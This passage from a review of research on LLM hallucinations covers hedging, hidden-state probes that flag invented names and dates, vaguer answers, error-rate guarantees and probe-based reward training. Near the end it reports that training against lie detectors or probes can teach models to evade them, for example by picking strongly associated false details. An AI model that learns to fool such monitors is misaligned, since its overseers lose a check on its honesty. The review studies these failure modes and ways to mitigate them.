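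The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but the wording distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). Even unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 64% for hedged ones.

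When questions lacked information needed to answer them, the models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases and answered the rest. Their error rate was 52.0%, up from 39.1% on complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. They stated what they had assumed or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

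The 75.3% depends on a strict definition of a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. If "likely" counted as a hedge, the figure would be lower. Also, 14 of the questions referred to answer options that the models couldn't see, so even the complete form of these questions had no clear answer.

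Models can hedge more usefully when users ask them to. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on people's ratings to convert the wording of an answer into a confidence score, and counted a refusal as zero confidence. The table gives the AUCs on SimpleQA. Tao and colleagues didn't measure agreement for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge if unsure | Stated number | Agreement between samples |
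|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's hedges much more informative but hardly changed GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4's stated numbers were no better than chance, so a model's usable information about its errors can appear in one format but not another. GPT-5-mini's high score without any instruction probably reflects its many refusals on SimpleQA more than its choice of words. Its score fell to 0.54 on NQ-Open, an easier set of questions.

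Training can also make hedges more informative. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B to match its wording to how much its own samples agreed. With no instruction to hedge, its AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, about as good as the agreement measure, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. Because the training target was agreement, this method would also teach a model to sound certain about any invention it repeats in every sample.

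## Signs of invention in the model's hidden states

A model can state the same invented date in every sample without hedging, so its output may give no sign that the date is a guess. Its hidden states may still differ from those for a date it has learned, just as they differ between known and unknown names. Researchers look for such differences with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a hidden state whether a detail is invented. A probe needs no extra samples, so it can score every token as the model writes it.

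### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes a token's hidden state h at one layer, which in Llama-3.3-70B is a list of 8,192 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of the products, and σ is the logistic function. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states for details they have already labelled as genuine or invented. They then adjust w and b, but not the language model itself, until the invented details get high probabilities and the genuine ones get low probabilities.

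The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. A very simple method can find a similar direction. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. The accuracy of scoring answers along this direction was within 2.1 percentage points of that of a probe trained on the same examples.

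A probe detects correlations, so it can show that a hidden state contains information about whether the model is inventing something, but not that the model uses that information. It can also learn from any other difference between the two sets of examples, such as topic or wording, so its results depend heavily on the choice of examples.

### Labelling invented details

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long answers full of names, dates and citations. They used LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts, and wrote a new set about ten times as large. The new prompts asked about specialised topics, people's lives and landmark American court cases, or asked for references. They used landmark cases because models often refused to discuss less famous ones, which left little to label. Each question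 ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, so the results apply to models that have been asked for detail.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked out each detail in the answers, searched the web for evidence, and marked the detail as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues counted details in the last two groups as invented, so they could mislabel a true but obscure detail.

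To audit the labels, a person independently checked 50 details and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into 100 reworded Wikipedia passages and ran the same labelling process. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. All the missed errors were in details Claude hadn't picked out to label. Wikipedia material is probably easier to verify than a chatbot's own inventions, so labelling may be less accurate in practice.

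### Why the training rule looks for the worst token

A label covers a whole phrase, but the mistake may lie in a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. A rule that demanded a high score for every token would penalise the probe for treating "born" and "in" as harmless. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two kinds of loss:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span-max loss

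The token loss and the span-max loss use the same penalty, which is −ln p for an invented item and −ln(1 − p) for a genuine one. The token loss applies it to every token, with ten times the weight on tokens inside a labelled detail. The span-max loss applies it once per detail, using the highest score of any token in that detail.

Suppose a probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. If the year is invented, the average token penalty is 2.10, but the span-max penalty is only 0.11. If the year is genuine, the span-max penalty is 2.30, and the probe can reduce it only by giving all four tokens low scores. Training begins with ω at 0, so the probe learns from every token, and ends with ω at 1, when only the highest score in each detail affects the penalty.

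### How many inventions the probes catch

The main tests used two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. In the larger model, the probe read layer 76 of 80. Obeso and colleagues also trained probes with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. With adapters, training can change the hidden states as well as the probe. The table gives the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

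| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

These probes were useful on the medical and mathematics sets, even though their training data contained no questions from either set. In the smaller model, they worked about equally well on dates, people and organisations.

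On long factual answers, the probe with adapters caught 72% of invented details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine ones. The linear probe caught 65% and semantic entropy 39%. If an answer contained 80 genuine details and 20 invented ones, the probe with adapters would flag about 14 inventions and 8 genuine details.

Asking the model about its own text worked much worse. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether one of their own sentences contained a hallucination, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question barely helped.

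Some features of the tests favour the probes. The same process produced the labels for training and testing, so a probe could learn Claude's labelling habits, including its treatment of obscure details. To measure semantic entropy in long answers, the researchers cut the text off just before each detail and sampled ten continuations. The continuations could differ simply because some moved on to another subject. The trivia test excluded borderline cases by using only questions the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

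Adapters also change what the model writes. With unrestricted adapters, Llama-3.1-8B's answers beat the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. Penalising changes to its next-token probabilities raised that share to 53% and kept the AUC at 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe.

In a few examples, lightly restricted adapters made Llama-3.3-70B more cautious and less specific. When asked to plan treatment for a woman with mania after childbirth, the original model gave doses for four drugs, including too low a dose of lithium. The version with adapters named similar drugs but gave no doses in the published excerpt. Obeso and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. Developers can also reward a model for text that a probe gives a good score, as in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

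### Stopping an answer partway

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a probe could make short answers more reliable. While a model answered SimpleQA questions, the probe scored each token. If any score passed 0.5, the system stopped the answer and returned "I don't know".

| Llama-3.3-70B | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 76.1% | 19.1% |
| Answers that were right | 27.9% | 50.4% |
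| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 21.2% | 9.6% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 54.9% | 9.5% |

The probe removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers but also more than half of the correct ones. Across all five models tested, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 46% to 71%. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too great for practical use. The system could only give the full answer or none, so it could not replace a doubtful date with a decade.

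### Where the signal appears

According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the tokens that state the exact answer, such as the date in a sentence about a birth. They also found that a model can encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one, and that probes transfer poorly from one dataset to another.

Part of the signal that a model will invent an answer is present before the answer begins. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small non-linear probe on Llama 2 7B's hidden state at the last token of the question. The probe's average accuracy in predicting whether the model would hallucinate was 84% across 15 kinds of task. The test was easier than ordinary use because the researchers labelled an answer only when three automatic quality measures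 agreed.

At this stage the model has not yet written a date, so the probe must be relying on information about the question or the model's ability to answer it, such as how familiar the subject is, rather than on whether a particular date is true.

### Errors that resemble recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or because it has learned a strong but false association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an example of each. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may give Portland as her birthplace. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago's, which may lead a model to answer that he was born there.

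To study the difference, researchers had two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, complete 12,293 sentences about people. The missing part of each sentence was someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers excluded questions about places because a city, a state and a country could all be correct answers.

They then blocked attention to the person's name, which stopped the model from using the name when it produced the answer. They measured the change in next-token probabilities with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied heavily on the name. They called all other errors unassociated. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below their own average.

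Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows how well various signals separated each kind of error from the correct answers, measured by AUC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
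| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The gap arises from how much information about the person the model moves to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. When the model answers correctly or makes an associated error, it moves a lot, so the hidden states there become quite different from one person to the next. When it makes an unassociated error, it moves little, so the hidden states remain similar and form a cluster that a probe can recognise. The hidden states for associated errors overlap with those for correct answers and form no such cluster.

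Popularity affects which kind of error is more likely. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by their Wikipedia page views.

| Result for Llama 3 8B | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of all errors about the least popular people and 29% of those about the most popular. Probes may therefore work best on obscure subjects. Users who mostly ask about famous people would see more of the errors that probes miss, though most errors about the most popular people were still unassociated.

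Training models to refuse gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, and another to refuse questions that had led to associated ones. They also trained both copies on correct answers. On new questions, the first copy refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, while the second refused only 33% of those that had led to associated errors.

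The first copy also refused questions at nearly the same rate whether the model had originally made an associated error (28%) or answered correctly (29.5%).

### Truth or recall

Researchers disagree about what probes detect. Some think a hidden state contains information about whether a statement is true. Cheang and colleagues argue instead that it mainly shows whether the model is recalling stored information about the subject, regardless of whether the result is true.

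| What the model writes | If probes detect truth | If probes detect recall |
|---|---|---|
| An invented birthday for an unknown person | Flagged | Flagged |
| A false detail strongly associated with a famous person | Flagged | Missed |
| A common misconception | Flagged | Missed |
| A correct guess based on a surname | Not flagged | Wrongly flagged |
| A correctly remembered fact | Not flagged | Not flagged |

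An invented citation can contain several of these. In the *Zicherman* citation from the Mata case, a probe that detected recall might flag the page number but not the case name and volume number, which are real. A probe that detected truth should flag the series of law reports, which is the first part that made the citation false.

Both views predict that probes will catch details that a model makes up because it has stored nothing relevant, so a high overall score is weak evidence for either view. In the test by Cheang and colleagues, 16% of Llama's errors were associated. A probe with an AUC of 0.69 on these errors and 0.93 on the rest would still have an overall AUC of 0.89. Obeso and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds of error, so their scores of 0.87 and 0.90 are compatible with either view.

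*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) provides some evidence that probes detect truth. It tested probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using only the half of the items on which each model was most confident. The models were wrong on 39% of these. Two kinds of probe still separated true items from false ones better than the models' own confidence did, with median AUC gains of 0.18 and 0.30. A probe that detected only recall should have had little advantage here. But a model's confidence is a weak baseline on questions it often gets confidently wrong, and a probe could also learn how the test's false statements tend to be worded.

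Armstrong and colleagues found that truth probes trained on science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA had nearly perpendicular directions in two of the three small models they compared. If hidden states had one general signal for truth, those directions should be roughly the same. A direction from the science questions worked on related subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect hidden states to predict refusal better than correctness. The model produces the refusal itself, so its hidden states must contain the information that leads to it. They need not contain information about whether an answer is correct, because that depends on facts outside the model. In the paper's tests, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt did, a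 gain within the noise.

Recall explains more of these results than truth does, but may not explain all of them. An AUC of 0.69 on associated errors is low but clearly above chance. The extra signal could reflect truth, or it could arise because false associations are slightly weaker than real memories.

### Reading another model's text

A probe might also detect the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues provide a test of this by applying probes to text that other models had written. They ran the finished text through the probe's own model and read the hidden states there. Across five models, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC for text that the probe's own model had written.

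The reading model has no access to the writer's hidden states or probabilities, so it can detect the writer's uncertainty only through traces in the text. Most of the signal is therefore probably available to any similar model. The signal could reflect whether a claim is true, which is the same for every reader, or how obscure the claim is, since different models tend to lack the same facts.

Probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state true facts that the smaller model reading the text doesn't know. A probe that detects recall would flag such facts as invented, so this explanation fits the view that probes detect recall. Larger models may also make errors that are harder to detect.

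Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for information that only the answering model has. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or a different model's. Across all the questions, probes trained on the model's own hidden states did little or no better. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions were hard for both.

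The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now gave a small advantage on factual questions, with AUC gains of up to 0.034 averaged over layers, but no advantage on mathematics. The results were similar for the larger Qwen3-32B, although it had no advantage on one of the three factual datasets. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about a model's own memory, but much less than the high scores of ordinary probes suggest.

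Other studies support this conclusion. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. In *Knowing Without Naming*, a probe was worse than P(True) at detecting when a model had failed to produce the right name. The paper concludes that the probe can be used as a warning signal but isn't evidence of self-knowledge beyond the shared difficulty of the questions.

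*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a separate observer model that reads other models' answers, which makes it useful for checking models whose hidden states are not public. Its probe had an average AUC of 0.86 across tasks, but it checked answers against documents supplied with the question, not against facts recalled from memory.

### New subjects and newer models

Probes often lose accuracy on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers, which are easier to label, had AUCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones.

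Accuracy can fall further when the task changes. When Ji and colleagues trained a probe on translation and tested it on question answering, its accuracy was 37.5%, worse than guessing at random between two equally common labels. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes a broader test of classifiers based on the activity of individual neurons, covering six subject areas and five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every model, the classifiers worked less well outside the subject they were trained on.

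Changes to the prompt seem to matter less. *HACK* (2025) reports that probes that detect a model's errors about facts it knows lost less than 5% of their performance when the prompt setting changed.

Very high scores on standard tests can also be misleading. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four sets of true and false material. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.943 for its best probe on matched pairs of true and false examples. But when the researchers applied the average direction from those pairs to model-generated text, the AUC was 0.477, about chance.

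A more complex probe doesn't clearly solve these problems. Aiersilan found that non-linear probes rarely improved the AUC by more than 0.01. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports a larger gain on long answers, with AUC rising from 0.90 to 0.95 on data from Obeso and colleagues. But recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%, and the paper's accuracy figures are identical to its AUCs, which suggests a reporting error.

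For some inventions, adding hidden states barely improves detection over using the output alone. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes a test of whether an identifier written by a model existed in a database. Adding hidden states raised the AUC by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model, because the output signals were already close to perfect. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.029 and 0.060, where the output was less informative.

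A probe has more time to detect a problem when a model reasons before answering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a model that runs its hidden states through the same layers several times. In responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758. Another language model that saw only the text did about as well (0.770), so the probe may have detected little that a careful reader would miss. The test measured whether final answers were correct, and only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong, so it is weak evidence of how well probes detect invented names and dates in reasoning models.

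## What a system can do with a warning signal

Probes and consistency checks miss some invented details and flag some true ones, so their value depends partly on what the system does with a flagged detail. The system can mark the detail, leave it out, replace it with a less exact one or look it up. Developers can also use the scores from these methods to retrain the model.

### What a flag tells the reader

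Suppose an answer contains 40 details, 4 of them invented, and a detector flags 70% of invented details and 10% of true ones. On average, it flags 2.8 of the 4 invented details, missing 1.2, and 3.6 of the 36 true ones. Only 44% of the flagged details are invented, because true details outnumber invented ones nine to one.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

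Here r is the share of invented details that the detector catches, f is the share of true details it wrongly flags, and π is the share of all details that are invented. The table shows results for the same detector on models that invent details at different rates.

| Details that are invented | Flags that are right | Unflagged details that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
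| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% |

If a model invents only 1% of its details, about 14 of every 15 flags are false alarms. A more accurate model therefore needs a stricter threshold to keep its flags reliable, but that threshold misses more inventions. In *Features as Rewards*, researchers at the company Goodfire ran probes on long answers from the open model Gemma-3-12B. At their chosen threshold, 85% of the flags were right, but the probes caught only 56% of the inventions.

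### Marking a detail or leaving it out

| Response to a flag | If the detail is false | If the detail is true |
|---|---|---|
| Mark it | The reader can check it | The reader may distrust it or waste time on it |
| Leave it out | The error disappears | The reader loses a fact |
| Give a less exact version | The new version may be true | The reader loses some precision |
| Look it up | A source may correct it | The search takes time and may find nothing |

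Marking an answer as uncertain keeps everything the model wrote, but the mark can be hard to interpret. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves open whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. Percentages can also be ambiguous. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) note in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that "an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is rather than how often such answers are right.

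Yona and colleagues propose giving such wording a fixed meaning, an approach they call faithful uncertainty. "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Developers can test this without knowing the right answer. But a model that gives the same false date every time would still sound certain.

Withholding doubtful answers also removes true ones, as Obeso and colleagues found when they ended each short answer at its first flagged token. In a long answer, the system has to act on individual details. If flags are independent and the false-alarm rate is 10%, an answer with 40 true details would have no flags only 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). A system that withheld every flagged answer would therefore withhold nearly all answers of this length. Deleting only the flagged details from the example above would remove, on average, 2.8 inventions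 and 3.6 facts.

### Answering at the level where samples agree

A less exact answer can keep the part the model gets right. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when the professor Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right.

Decoding with response aggregation (DRAG) samples several answers and has a language model write the most informative answer consistent with all of them. For Bils, that answer is "1958". If the samples share nothing useful, DRAG returns "I don't know".

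To test it, they added correct but less exact answers to 12,452 questions. For example, "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches at any level. A separate informativeness score is 1 for the most exact answer (level 1) and exp(−λ(i − 1)) for the answer at level i, where λ sets how quickly the score falls.

With ordinary decoding, accepting the less exact answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the two PaLM 2 models tested seldom gave them. With DRAG, the gain was nearly 20 points. For the smaller model, both DRAG and prompts that allowed "I don't know" cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. With those prompts, the model abstained on about 20% of questions. With DRAG, it abstained on 7% and gave a correct but less exact answer to 20%.

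The benefit was greatest for rare subjects. The accuracy of exact answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular, while DRAG's accuracy at any level of detail stopped falling. The models therefore seem to have some information about rare subjects. However, Yona and colleagues warn that less exact answers are also easier to guess, for example from a Russian-sounding name.

### Training a model to choose the level

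DRAG needs several samples for every answer. Ellinger and Groh instead tried to teach models to give the right level of detail in a single answer. They collected the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people and sampled 20 answers to each question from the model before training it. The training target was the most exact value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. If the 20 dates differed in the day but 17 fell in 1879, the target was "1879". If no value had enough support, the target was "I don't know".

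They added examples from the question set that Yona, Aharoni and Geva had built, and used a recognition test to choose the training targets. To pass, a correct answer had to get a higher probability from the model than 20 wrong answers of the same kind, under three wordings of the question. The training target was the most exact answer that passed, provided that every less exact answer passed too.

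Neither target depends only on what is true. Gemma 4 31B gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year in all 20 samples, so that was the consensus answer, although the reference date is 1893.

To compare answers at different levels, Ellinger and Groh gave a wrong answer −1, an abstention 0 and a correct answer a score between 0 and 1:

G(ℓ) = ln(U₀/U(ℓ)) / ln(U₀/U*)

For dates, U₀ is 1,000 years, U(ℓ) is the length of the period given in the answer, and U* is one day. A correct century scores 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54, a month 0.73 and a day 1. The engineer has a 90% probability of having been born in the 1870s, so naming the decade has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.36 − 0.1, or 0.22. Naming a day has an expected score of almost −1.

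Under this rule, answering beats abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 1/(1 + G). That threshold is 50% for a day, 65% for a year, 74% for a decade and 85% for a century. A vaguer answer needs a higher chance of being right because it earns less.

The table gives the accuracy and average score (multiplied by 100) on dates. The "best fixed level" cuts all of the original model's answers down to the same level, which Ellinger and Groh chose after seeing the test results.

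| Model | Original | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8%, score −73.5 | 87.1%, score 3.4 | 56.0%, score 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4%, score −23.8 | 74.5%, score 15.0 | 69.5%, score 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0%, score 20.0 | 84.0%, score 29.3 | 70.1%, score 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0%, score −2.6 | 83.3%, score 29.9 | 62.6%, score 15.5 |

Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53%, so about 36% of its answers had the right year but a wrong day or month. For LFM, the best fixed level of precision was the century, which made 87% of its answers correct but left them with very little information.

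Training beat the fixed level in the three smaller models, though barely for LFM. Those models' scores on places also rose by 17 to 44 points. Ministral's accuracy on places fell from 44.1% to 31.9% as its score rose, which suggests it had replaced some wrong guesses with abstentions.

Gemma's score on dates rose, but by less than the fixed level achieved, and its score on places fell from 19.2 to 16.5. On other kinds of question, such as who wrote a book, its accuracy rose by 11 points, but the original model's answers did better in an automatic comparison. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original model won, the trained model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the fixed requirement of 16 agreeing samples made it answer too often. Simply asking the untrained Gemma for the most specific answer it could reliably give raised its score on places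 to 33.0.

The comparison also shows how a scoring rule can favour uninformative answers. The rule ranked any correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error, so generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

### Setting a limit on errors

None of these methods lets a developer choose an error rate in advance. Jiang and colleagues tried to provide this by borrowing from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use a set of labelled examples to set a threshold. Their method has four steps:

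1. Sample 100 answers to a question and group them by meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the groups closest to it in meaning. For the date of Brexit, "2019" would join "2020" before "2016" does, even if more samples gave 2016.
3. Have a language model write a claim that covers the groups collected so far. Each larger collection gives a less exact claim.
4. Use labelled questions to decide how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover.

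If 45 samples say 1879, 20 say 1878 and the rest are scattered, a requirement of 60 would lead to a claim such as "in 1878 or 1879". To choose the requirement, the method tests each possible value against the hypothesis that its error rate is above the developer's limit, ε. It keeps only values for which the labelled questions reject that hypothesis. The guarantee is:

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted risk that an unlucky set of labelled questions leads to a bad choice. The guarantee holds only if users' questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. It covers the average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular date is correct.

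Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, using half of the SimpleQA questions to set the requirement and the other half for testing. Accuracy on the test half stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower edge, so the claims were not much vaguer than the limit required. The guarantee also held on 4,289 questions from Google searches.

A true claim can still be useless. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. When given "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" and asked for moderate confidence, it wrote that he was born "in the year 1994". When asked for higher confidence, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

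### Less exact claims in long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some well known and others invented. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split each answer into single claims and asked the model how confident it was in each. For every doubtful claim, the model wrote a series of less specific versions and scored those too. The system kept the most specific version that scored above a confidence threshold and dropped the claim if none did. The model then combined the results into a new text.

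To measure how much information survived, they counted how many entities in the database Wikidata fit a claim:

I = 1 − ln(entities that fit the claim) / ln(all entities of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

Across five models, rewriting doubtful claims instead of deleting them lowered the average error rate by a relative 21% for biographies and 13% for other factual questions, with the same amount of information retained. Compared with simply asking the model to revise each doubtful claim, the reductions were 7% and 8%. The choice of warning signal also mattered. In one test, the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.74, while P(True) had an AUC of 0.35, which is worse than chance.

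Goren and colleagues also offer a guarantee on the error rate. For each claim in a labelled set, they find the lowest threshold at which the system would choose a correct version. With 999 claims and a target error rate of 10%, they use the 900th lowest of these thresholds. If the assumptions hold, the true error rate falls between about 8% and 12% in 95% of such calibrations.

The main assumption is that the labelled claims and the new claim are exchangeable, meaning any order is equally likely. This is doubtful for claims from the same biography, because a model that confuses two people will get many details wrong together. A thousand claims from 20 biographies may therefore give a much less reliable threshold than the formula implies. When Goren and colleagues set thresholds on general factual questions and applied them to biographies, the error rates roughly matched the targets, but the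 trade-off was worse.

The extra steps increased the time gpt-oss-120b took on ten biographies from 109 to 281 seconds. At a strict threshold, the share of claims without support in Wikipedia fell from 81% to 64%, and the answers kept 76% of their information. Telling the model to reason for longer instead took 231 seconds and lowered the share only to 79%. With the extra steps, the smaller gpt-oss-20b went from 8.5 to 80 seconds, and its answers kept only 36% of their information at the same threshold.

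A language model then judged each pair of answers three times for which would be more useful to the person who asked. The majority verdict favored the rewritten answer in 58 of 100 pairs and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2, however, it favored the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the rewritten answer in only 3, often because both were about equally correct and the original contained more information. Less exact wording seems to help most when the original answer has many errors to remove.

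At very strict thresholds, the text can become too vague to be useful. When asked why a friend had stopped replying after an argument, the system answered, "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which describes a similar method, warns that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy. It recommends reporting both how much detail remains and how much of the text is supported.

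### Rewarding a model for fixing its inventions

Developers can also build the detector into training. *Features as Rewards* used four probes on Gemma-3-12B. One found each checkable detail in a long answer, and a second estimated whether the detail was invented. When the second probe's score was high, the system prompted the model separately to keep, retract or correct the detail.

The remaining two probes supplied the reward. One scored retractions, which had to identify the false detail and admit uncertainty, and the other scored corrections, which also had to supply a true replacement. The system multiplied the probe's score by ratings for readability and relevance, so a correction that scored poorly on any of the three received little reward. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the researchers steered the model towards a mixture of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

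The complete system reduced invented details by 58%. It generated 32 candidate fixes for each flagged detail and used the probes to choose one. The reduction had three sources:

| Source | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The trained model invented less before any fix | 10 points |
| Fixes placed in the text made the model invent less afterwards | 35 points |
| Fixes resolved inventions directly | 13 points |

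The largest part of the 58% reduction came from the fixes' effect on later text, which fits the evidence that each new token depends on what the model has already written. The reduction was 31% when the fixes were kept out of the running text. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when the system monitored it and inserted its own fixes, so monitoring accounts for roughly half of the 58%.

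The trained model gave 63.4 checkable details per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it wasn't simply saying less, although the count fell to 59.1 with fixes in the text. Repeated fixes occasionally made the text break down. The system caught only 56% of the inventions. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The same grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement could reflect that grader's tendencies.

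A model trained on a probe's scores may learn to fool the probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work in which training with lie detectors taught models either to be honest or to evade the detectors, depending on the set-up. If probes meant to detect invention mainly detect recall, a model could score well by choosing false details that it associates strongly with the subject.

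The Goodfire researchers tried to prevent evasion by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that changes to the trained model's hidden states wouldn't affect how the probes scored a given text. They found no sign of evasion after 360 training steps, but accept that longer training might produce it. The incentive to use probes is strong, since computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for grading by Gemini.

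### Looking details up

Unlike a change of wording, a search can supply a fact that the model never learned. Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a model with search tools still needs a warning signal to decide when to search and how to weigh a result that conflicts with its memory. In the 40-detail example, looking up only the flagged details would take six or seven searches instead of 40, but the 1.2 invented details that weren't flagged would stay in the answer.

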